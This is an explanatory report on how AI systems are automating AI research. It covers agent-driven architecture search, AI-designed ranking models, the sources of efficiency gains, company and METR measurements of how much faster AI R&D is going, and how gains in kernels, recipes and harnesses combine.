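In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network design others for recognizing images. The designer network picked settings layer by layer, such as the size and number of filters. The system trained each design and used its accuracy as the designer network's reward. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time, and the best one rivaled the leading human designs.

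Later methods needed far less compute, but it wasn't clear how much their search strategies contributed. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) tried random search, which builds designs from the same components without learning from earlier results. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. People had already done much of the design work by choosing components that worked, so most combinations were decent and a better search could add little.

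In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and a set of possible variations on it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that set. In other systems, the model writes new mechanisms directly as code instead of defining a set of variations to search.

That freedom allows new kinds of mistakes. For example, a bug that lets a language model see the tokens it is supposed to predict makes the loss very low but the model useless. Search systems therefore need a causality check, which changes later tokens in a text and confirms that everything computed for earlier tokens stays the same.

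### ASI-ARCH

The best-known system of this kind is ASI-ARCH, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, so long texts take much less computation, but the model can lose earlier information. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a human-designed model that corrects its memory when it retrieves the wrong information.

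One agent reads summaries of past experiments and ideas from about 100 papers, then writes a new design. A second trains the design and fixes bugs, and a third compares the result with related designs and records the lessons. A design's score depends equally on its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

| Stage | Model size (parameters) | Training text | Outcome |
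|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,350 of 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | 105 of about 150 designs counted as state of the art |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 designs tested |

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for the search. The best design averaged 52.01% on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues correctly describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but the two gains are 0.97 and 0.34 percentage points.

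Differences that small are hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison. The five finalists also gained an average of only 0.29 points on new benchmarks, compared with 0.77 on those used in the search.

The new designs are also slower. They trained at 68% to 82% of DeltaNet's speed and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more in the time the new designs took. It's quite possible that the extra text would have erased the difference.

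The ideas were not very new either. A language model traced where the components of the 105 successful designs came from and classed only 6.6% as original, compared with 10.4% for the other designs. The rest came from human papers or from the system's own earlier experiments. The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, both standard components. Given these results, the paper's first title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, seems somewhat overstated.

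There is better evidence that the method's success is not just luck. Two shorter reruns with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved at nearly the same rate. When the system applied rules learned from DeltaNet to three other model families, all three improved, though only one by more than half a point. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same comparison with Mamba2, but its figures match so closely that it is probably the same result rather than a replication.

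### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that searched more widely. It started from five human designs, including a GPT-style Transformer and Mamba2. Genesys divides each architecture into a tree of small units, so that agents can rewrite one unit or combine units from two designs. One agent proposes a change and another reviews it. Other agents then write the code unit by unit, with automatic checks at every step. About 92% of designs ended up as valid code, compared with 30% without the automatic checker.

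The system tested about 1,000 designs at 14 million parameters, fewer at each larger size, and only five at 350 million. The best of those five effectively tied with the GPT-style model, averaging 61.81% on nine tests against 61.78%. The other four did worse than both the GPT-style model and Mamba2.

Cheng and colleagues also report that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine tests. But they counted whichever of their five designs did best on each test, and all five were needed to reach six wins.

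### Stronger results in 2026

Perhaps the most careful search so far used GPT-6 Astra. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up 16 agents with different scientific specialties, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems. They gave every design the same training compute, so architectures that needed more compute per token were trained on less text. They also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). These two rules avoid the main weakness of the ASI-ARCH comparison.

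Four agents developed the winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). The first added a small second memory that supplies the same context to every lookup. Two others refined it, and then a revision updated the main memory before the shared context, which made reasoning and retrieval worse. The fourth agent reversed the order, so the shared context absorbs an error first and the main memory corrects what is left.

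| Test | GDN2, 150 million parameters | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on the LAMBADA story test (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

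CFDN won in every category at the larger size, so the search found a real improvement. But results from the small models were a poor guide to its strengths at that size. The four-point gain in finding planted facts shrank to 0.43 points, while a slight loss in common-sense reasoning became the largest gain in accuracy.

The agents' specialties seem to have helped. On the search's own scale, where GDN2 scores 0, CFDN scored 1.04. A team without specialties reached only 0.54 and found its best design in round 22 of 80. But each version of the team apparently ran only one search, so luck could explain part of the gap.

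ASI-ARCH and Liu and colleagues both compare their designs with other linear models. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares its designs with a standard Transformer, Meta's Llama 3.2. The agents tested tiny models for 24 hours and produced 14 architectures, some of which mix attention with Mamba layers. At one billion parameters, the best Transformer-based design improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and the best mixed design improved it by 3.8%.

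An agent can also change an architecture while the model is still training. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent looks for what a network is failing to learn and adds small programs to it as new layers. One Transformer could run classical algorithms on input sizes from its training data but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The added layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%.

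The company then had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash change its own architecture. The model added a layer that reads its own internal state, and its score on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. This is an early company result, and being better at contest mathematics doesn't necessarily make a model better at redesigning itself. Still, few other experiments in this layer of the AI stack have had a model change its own architecture.

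### In use at YouTube

Recommendation systems already use AI-designed architectures. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve the models that rank videos on YouTube. One agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes changes and tests them on past data. A second picks the most promising changes for trials on live traffic. People supply the initial research idea and review the final results.

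After exploring hundreds of options, the agent replaced part of the network with two parallel paths and multiplied their outputs, so that one path gates the other. This raised YouTube's main site-wide metric by 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.11%. A different architectural change raised the local metric on another part of the site by 1.10%. Neither idea was new. Wang and colleagues liken the gate to an existing design, and the other change was Wide & Deep, which Google published in 2016.

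The gains are about as small as those human engineers make on such a mature system. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the team's manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric. Other companies have reported similar work. Agents in *RecEvolve* (2026) improved a production retrieval model in live traffic, and those in *MLE Agents* (2026) raised search volume by 0.23% by changing a search-ranking model.

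Recommendation models suit this approach because they train in hours and the company can test them on real users straight away. No developer appears to have announced a released language model with an architecture that an AI agent designed, although the leading companies publish little about their architectures. NVIDIA did, however, use conventional architecture search to shrink Meta's Llama models for some of its released Nemotron models.

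### Why good designs are hard to recognize

Agents can produce thousands of plausible architectures, and a program can score them, but scores that take little computation are not very informative. In ASI-ARCH's search, 76% of designs passed the first test, so it ruled out only 24%. A final check took nearly 1,000 times as much computation as a search run, so only five designs got one. Even a final check used less than a hundredth of the computation that a notable language model used in 2023.

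The choice of score also changes what the search finds. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with text prediction as the only goal, the winning design had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.40 instead of 52.33) but did worse on everything else they measured. Text prediction scores average over millions of tokens, which hides the few that show whether a model can retrieve a fact.

A new architecture also has to run well on software built for the old ones. People have spent years tuning attention kernels, and serving systems manage memory around the key-value cache. A new mechanism has neither advantage, so it can need less arithmetic and still run slower. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a limitation of Genesys, which couldn't easily account for hardware-specific work like FlashAttention. Better automatic kernel writing could help architecture search by giving each candidate a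 decent kernel before anyone judges its speed.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

According to an influential estimate, a 2023 algorithm for training language models could match a 2012 algorithm with 1/22,000 of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which changes were responsible for this improvement.

They first removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold. So efficiency gains don't always multiply together as neatly as Brown told Anthropic's investors.

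That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The scaling law used for training recipes shows how this can happen. If two architectures have the same irreducible loss but different exponents α, then

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

where C is the compute that the old architecture uses. With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so using 10,000 times as much compute makes the new architecture's advantage 6.3 times as large.

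Extrapolating their measurements to 2023 gives the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

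Two changes thus account for 88% of the total, and only one is an architecture. The other came from a 2022 study that corrected the training recipe. Developers had been following a 2020 rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into data.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond these experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 figure a lot. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and far less time tuning LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still made up most of the total.

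The study's omissions are perhaps more serious. It has no experiments on data, although DCLM claims a tenfold efficiency gain from better data alone. It stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. And it counts arithmetic operations, so it misses FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing them. Whitfill (2025) argues that the 22,000 figure itself may be about ten times too high, which would leave no gap to explain.

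### Do architecture ideas limit progress?

Anthropic argues that AI doesn't need great ideas to speed up AI research. Ideas like the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work.

The efficiency figures partly support this. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from roughly 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to over 350-fold at 2023 levels. That growth required more chips and a great deal of engineering, but no new architecture of comparable importance. Mixture-of-experts models, Anthropic's other example, account for only about a factor of 2 in the reconstruction.

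But the same figures support the opposite view, that choosing the right idea is the hard part. If most of the gain came from one architecture, a system that only refines existing designs could miss the next big gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, and warn that these may look unimpressive in small tests.

An automated search that relies on small tests can underestimate or miss improvements that matter most in larger models. It would probably have kept the Transformer, because a modern version beat the LSTM 7.9-fold even at the smallest scale considered, but it would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage. The corrected rule for balancing model size and data is more worrying. It was almost exactly as efficient as the old rule at the sizes where researchers had developed the old one, and the difference appeared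 only in larger models. A search at the smaller sizes would have had no reason to prefer the corrected rule.

So the disagreement is partly about timing. Agents can speed up work on Transformers as long as Transformers keep improving with more compute and better engineering. If that improvement stalled, the shortage of new architectures would matter much more. Anthropic accepts that getting past a stall might require a successor to the Transformer, but considers a stall unlikely.

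To supply that successor, AI would have to find a design whose advantage grows with scale. Pepe and colleagues report that one of their Transformer-based designs, AIRAformer-C, scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2. But their designs went up to only three billion parameters, so it would take a much larger training run to confirm that the advantage keeps growing.

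## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

Most tests of how well AI does work in the stack cover one layer under controlled conditions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their everyday research AI does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated whether this use of AI was making Anthropic's models improve faster.

People often confuse three quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each person who uses AI, and the speed at which the models improve. At Anthropic they are far apart:

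| Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | April to June 2026 |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output | 4 times what they would produce without AI (median) | March 2026 |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 |

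### From code to output per person

The share of code written by Claude is the least informative of these measures because it doesn't show whether engineers merge more code than before. Claude's share is 80% if an engineer writes as much as before and Claude writes four times that amount, so the engineer merges five times as much code. It is also 80% if the engineer writes a fifth as much as before, Claude writes the rest, and the total stays the same.

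The eightfold rise shows that total code output grew, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so they didn't save four years of planned work.

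Coding is also only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time, by Amdahl's law even instant coding only doubles that person's output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's effective output, and in every model it more than doubled. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

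Anthropic's staff poll avoids the problem of counting lines of code. Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was around 4x. Faster coding alone could explain a 4x gain only if coding had previously taken at least 75% of their time, so either Claude also sped up much of their other work or the estimates are too high. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

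There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticized the small sample and the framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also cited its own research finding that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Poor calibration probably affects the March poll too.

### From output per person to faster progress

Even a true fourfold gain in output wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

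software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. If labor rises fivefold and compute stays the same, software progress becomes 5^0.55 ≈ 2.4 times as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up by less than that, because part of it comes from larger training runs rather than better software.

Estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5x. Anthropic had estimated about 40x, roughly ten times the uplift it observed, but Redwood Research thinks 40x would do much more than double progress. A true 4x uplift would bring Anthropic fairly close to a doubling by Redwood Research's estimate, but leave it far short by Anthropic's own. A poll can't settle this disagreement, so it is worth measuring the models directly.

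### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates individual work tasks. The company sampled 20% of the relevant staff each week in July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家, it arranged the tasks in a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are the most detailed. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated each task from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

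In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (a rating of 4), up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. On roughly two-thirds of the work (a rating of 3), Claude collaborated while people still made the decisions. In total, over 90% of the work had a rating of at least 3.

The work may have changed less than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them into level 4 at about the same time. The same effect could make the index rise quickly and then slow down, even if the models improved at a steady rate.

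Anthropic also compared Claude's ratings with its staff's. Claude's rating exactly matched a staff member's 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time. Claude may match more often because it is good at predicting the most common answer, which doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. For example, if half the staff would rate a task 3, a quarter would rate it 2 and a quarter 4, two people picked at random would agree 37.5% of the time, but a rater who always answered 3 would agree with a staff member 50% of the time.

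The bigger problem is that people who do this work often put the same task at different levels, and the 26% depends on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If the standard stayed the same, the rise since February is too large to come from rating differences alone, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

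Directing the AI still takes a good deal of human effort. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. Anthropic's figures look better. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, and Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, so the gap isn't just due to a looser definition of success. But Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and both companies rely on AI to judge the results.

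OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's working time. The median researcher used over $600 worth of inference a day at public prices. These figures measure how much work agents attempt, including work on bad ideas.

The number of experiments per researcher is a more relevant measure, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Here too, AI is only one possible cause, because the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

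OpenAI also has a self-improvement index for its models, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. These scores are evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show how much of the company's research the models do.

### Which parts of the work agents do

Anthropic's 26% is an average over all its AI research and development, so it can't show whether Claude leads more of the work on kernels than on architectures. OpenAI gives some indication of where agents are used most. It sorted the tokens its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories of work, which range from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown by August. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the tokens.

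These categories span the seven layers, but they match some layers better than others. Much of the work on kernels, inference serving and harnesses is writing and fixing code, which agents do a lot of. Monitoring runs is part of developing training recipes. Deciding which recipe or architecture to use in a full-size run is high-level planning, which agents do the least of. This is consistent with the experiments, in which AI was better at improving code than at picking ideas that work at scale.

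Token counts exaggerate the contrast, however. A decision to abandon an architecture may fit in one paragraph, while the code for testing it runs to thousands of lines. Agents could therefore greatly influence planning while using few tokens on it.

More direct evidence about infrastructure comes from OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours so it could improve other systems instead. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people.

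### Can Claude choose the next step?

If agents become good at planning research, people will have much less left to do. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's.

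Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher makes the right choice 90% of the time and a model 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test includes only the researcher's mistakes, the model will win 60% of the comparisons despite having much worse judgment. A fair comparison would need a random sample of all the researchers' decisions.

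Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test mainly to compare models, which makes more sense because every model faced the same moments. But a judge from the same model family may favor the same steps as the models it grades. Proposing one good step is also much easier than running a whole investigation or choosing which problem to work on.

### METR's estimate

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

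METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

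Unreleased models make the case for accelerating progress much stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models also lie above the old trend, which a single jump can't easily explain.

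Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

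Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, and Chan and colleagues warn that benchmark results may not reflect how much AI automates real research. METR's other findings suggest that the automation is still partial. In Globaia's summary, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life".

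Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. The report adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

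The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report also showed how much the wording of such claims matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version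 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What caused the acceleration

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help, Anthropic's models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

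The cause of an acceleration matters because a new training method can double the pace of progress while people still do nearly all the work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, and companies began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI can hardly have done much of the research behind these advances, since Claude Opus 3, released that March, could complete only software tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR's baseline starts at about the time of this acceleration, so the recent doubling comes on top of most of the earlier one.

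Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate gives AI too much credit. Ruling out training compute as an explanation still leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute, since otherwise they couldn't test all their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labor and experimental compute doubles software progress, with labor responsible for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

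The disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the gain. But if progress depends this heavily on experimental compute, AI labor alone would speed it up much less, and Tadepalli argues that regulators could slow it by restricting that compute.

None of this identifies which layers produced the faster progress, but pretraining loss could help narrow it down. OpenAI published the trend in its models' loss in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's in December. Better pretraining data, recipes and architectures all lower this loss, and faster kernels can lower it by allowing more training on the same chips. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so better practice environments don't affect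 it. Better harnesses don't either, although both can raise benchmark scores. If a company's benchmark scores began rising faster while its loss kept falling at the old rate, most of the acceleration would probably have come from post-training or the harness.

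## How much does a gain in each layer speed up AI progress?

Company-wide figures don't show each layer's effect separately, so estimating how much a gain in one layer speeds up progress means tracing how that gain leads to the next, better model. Some gains give a company more computing power. Others get a better model out of the same computing power, or make the agents that do the research more capable.

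### How a gain reaches the next model

Faster kernels, compilers and serving software let the same chips do more work. An AI company can use the extra capacity for a longer training run or more experiments, or sell it to customers. Selling it can also help research indirectly. OpenAI (2026) describes a "flywheel" in which efficient infrastructure leads to better models and products, whose revenue pays for more infrastructure. This route is slow and depends on how much money goes back into research. Faster serving helps research more directly when the users are the company's own research agents, or when a model is producing answers for reinforcement learning.

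Better data, recipes and architectures don't make the chips faster, but they raise what a unit of training compute buys. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain. As Gundlach and colleagues define it, a new training method has a gain of f(C) if it can match the old method's result at compute C while using only

C / f(C)

A twofold gain therefore helps a training run as much as doubling the number of chips. It doesn't help with serving customers' requests unless the new model is also cheaper to run.

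A better harness can improve an agent's research on its next run. How much that helps depends on what was slowing the research. A better harness saves experiments that agents were wasting on bugs, but it helps very little if they were already running good experiments and waiting for chips.

### A worked example

Take an invented company where certain kernels account for half of all compute time. Engineers make those kernels 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole becomes

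1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.3) ≈ 1.13

times as fast. The company can do 13% more of everything, including training, experiments and serving.

Assuming that new kernels could speed up half of training time is generous for language models. Agarwal and colleagues found that new kernels could be used in only 16.1% of one model's training time, and making that share 1.3 times as fast would make training as a whole 1.04 times as fast. Reaching half would require speeding up matrix multiplications too.

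Suppose researchers find a recipe that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.2. A run that took 100 days now takes 83. For training alone, this is a larger gain than the one from kernels. But if training takes 60% of the company's compute and serving takes 40%, the company's total compute needs fall by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1.2) ≈ 1.11, slightly less than with the kernel gain. Which gain is larger depends on how the company divides its compute between training and serving.

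A better harness speeds up progress by reducing the number of failed experiments. Suppose the agents run 1,000 equally large experiments a month, and 300 produce nothing useful because of bugs or bad set-ups. If a better harness halves the failures, 850 experiments succeed instead of 700, or 1.21 times as many on the same compute. Preventing every failure would give at most 1.43 times as many, and after that the agents would need better ideas, smaller experiments or more chips. If the faster kernels also make room for 1,130 experiments, about 960 succeed, or 1.37 times the original number.

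AI progress doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of successful experiments or the amount of compute. In Greenblatt's simple model, where software progress grows with research compute to the power of 0.45, 13% more compute with the same labor would make software progress about 6% faster.

### When gains multiply and when they overlap

The faster kernels and the better recipe both shorten training. If their gains are independent, they multiply to a speedup of 1.13 × 1.2 ≈ 1.36. Whether they are independent depends on where the recipe saves time. In a run that originally took 100 hours, the faster kernels alone save 11.5 hours and the recipe alone saves 16.7.

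| Where the recipe's saving comes from | Hours with both changes | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training steps, so all the work shrinks equally | 73.7 | 1.36 |
| Only work outside the improved kernels | 71.8 | 1.39 |
| Only work inside the improved kernels | 75.6 | 1.32 |
| Work that includes everything the faster kernels had saved | 83.3 | 1.20 |

The last row could happen if the new kernels were faster because they skipped a useless calculation, and the recipe then removed that calculation altogether. The two improvements would then give the company only one gain. In the second row, the combined gain slightly exceeds the product of the two separate gains because the recipe removes work that the kernels couldn't speed up, so the improved kernels apply to a larger share of what remains.

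Gains from separate changes often seem to overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the architecture and the recipe, and measured a gain well under half the product of the separate gains. For the same reason, adding up the gains that separate teams announce over a year would probably exaggerate a company's progress.

### Ceilings

| Layer | Known ceiling | When a gain takes effect |
|---|---|---|
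| Kernels | The roofline | Often the same day |
| Compilers | The roofline of the chips they compile for | After testing and a new release |
| Inference serving | The speed, memory and network of the chips | Within days, once it passes tests on real traffic |
| Data pipeline | None known | In the next training run |
| Agent harness | What the model and the available compute allow | On the agent's next run |
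| Training recipe | None known | In the next trained model |
| Architecture | None known | Usually in the next model trained from scratch |

Some of the work in a training run is already about as fast as the hardware allows. After each training step, the optimizer has to read every weight and its gradient and write the new weight. For the 14-billion-parameter model that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, this meant moving 88 GB, which should take about 59 milliseconds at the memory speed the chip can sustain and actually took 56. No rewritten kernel can make this update meaningfully faster. It took 18.2% of training time, so even if everything else took no time, training would be only 5.5 times as fast.

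The calculation of that limit assumes two bytes for each number, so an optimizer that needed only one would halve the minimum time, provided the model still learned equally well.

The ceiling can also be far above what anyone achieves, as with Jalapeño, an inference chip OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that 128 of the chips have enough memory bandwidth to read a one-trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times a second. If each token needed one full read, a single user could get about 2,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports a top speed of 694 tokens a second per user on a model of that size. The comparison is rough, because the test may have used fewer chips and such models don't read all their weights for every token. But much of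 the gap comes from chips waiting for data from one another, and better software can reduce that waiting.

Nobody knows how far better recipes could reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given loss. The scaling law has a floor, E, below which the loss can't fall, which limits how good the model's predictions can get but doesn't limit this reduction in compute.

### Delays

An improvement that takes effect sooner can help with more of the improvements that follow. If a company trains a new model every six months, a better training recipe discovered just after a run begins can't be used until the next run. A harness change made on the same day helps the company's agents during those six months, including in their search for better recipes.

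Long delays also make mistakes harder to notice. A team that adopts a bad recipe may find out only after months of training, when it has already made other changes that depend on that recipe.

Models that edit their own weights could shorten the wait. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. Its results improved for eight rounds in a row, and it gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models got no benefit or were damaged. The method is still a long way from replacing a training run.

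### Does one gain make the next one easier?

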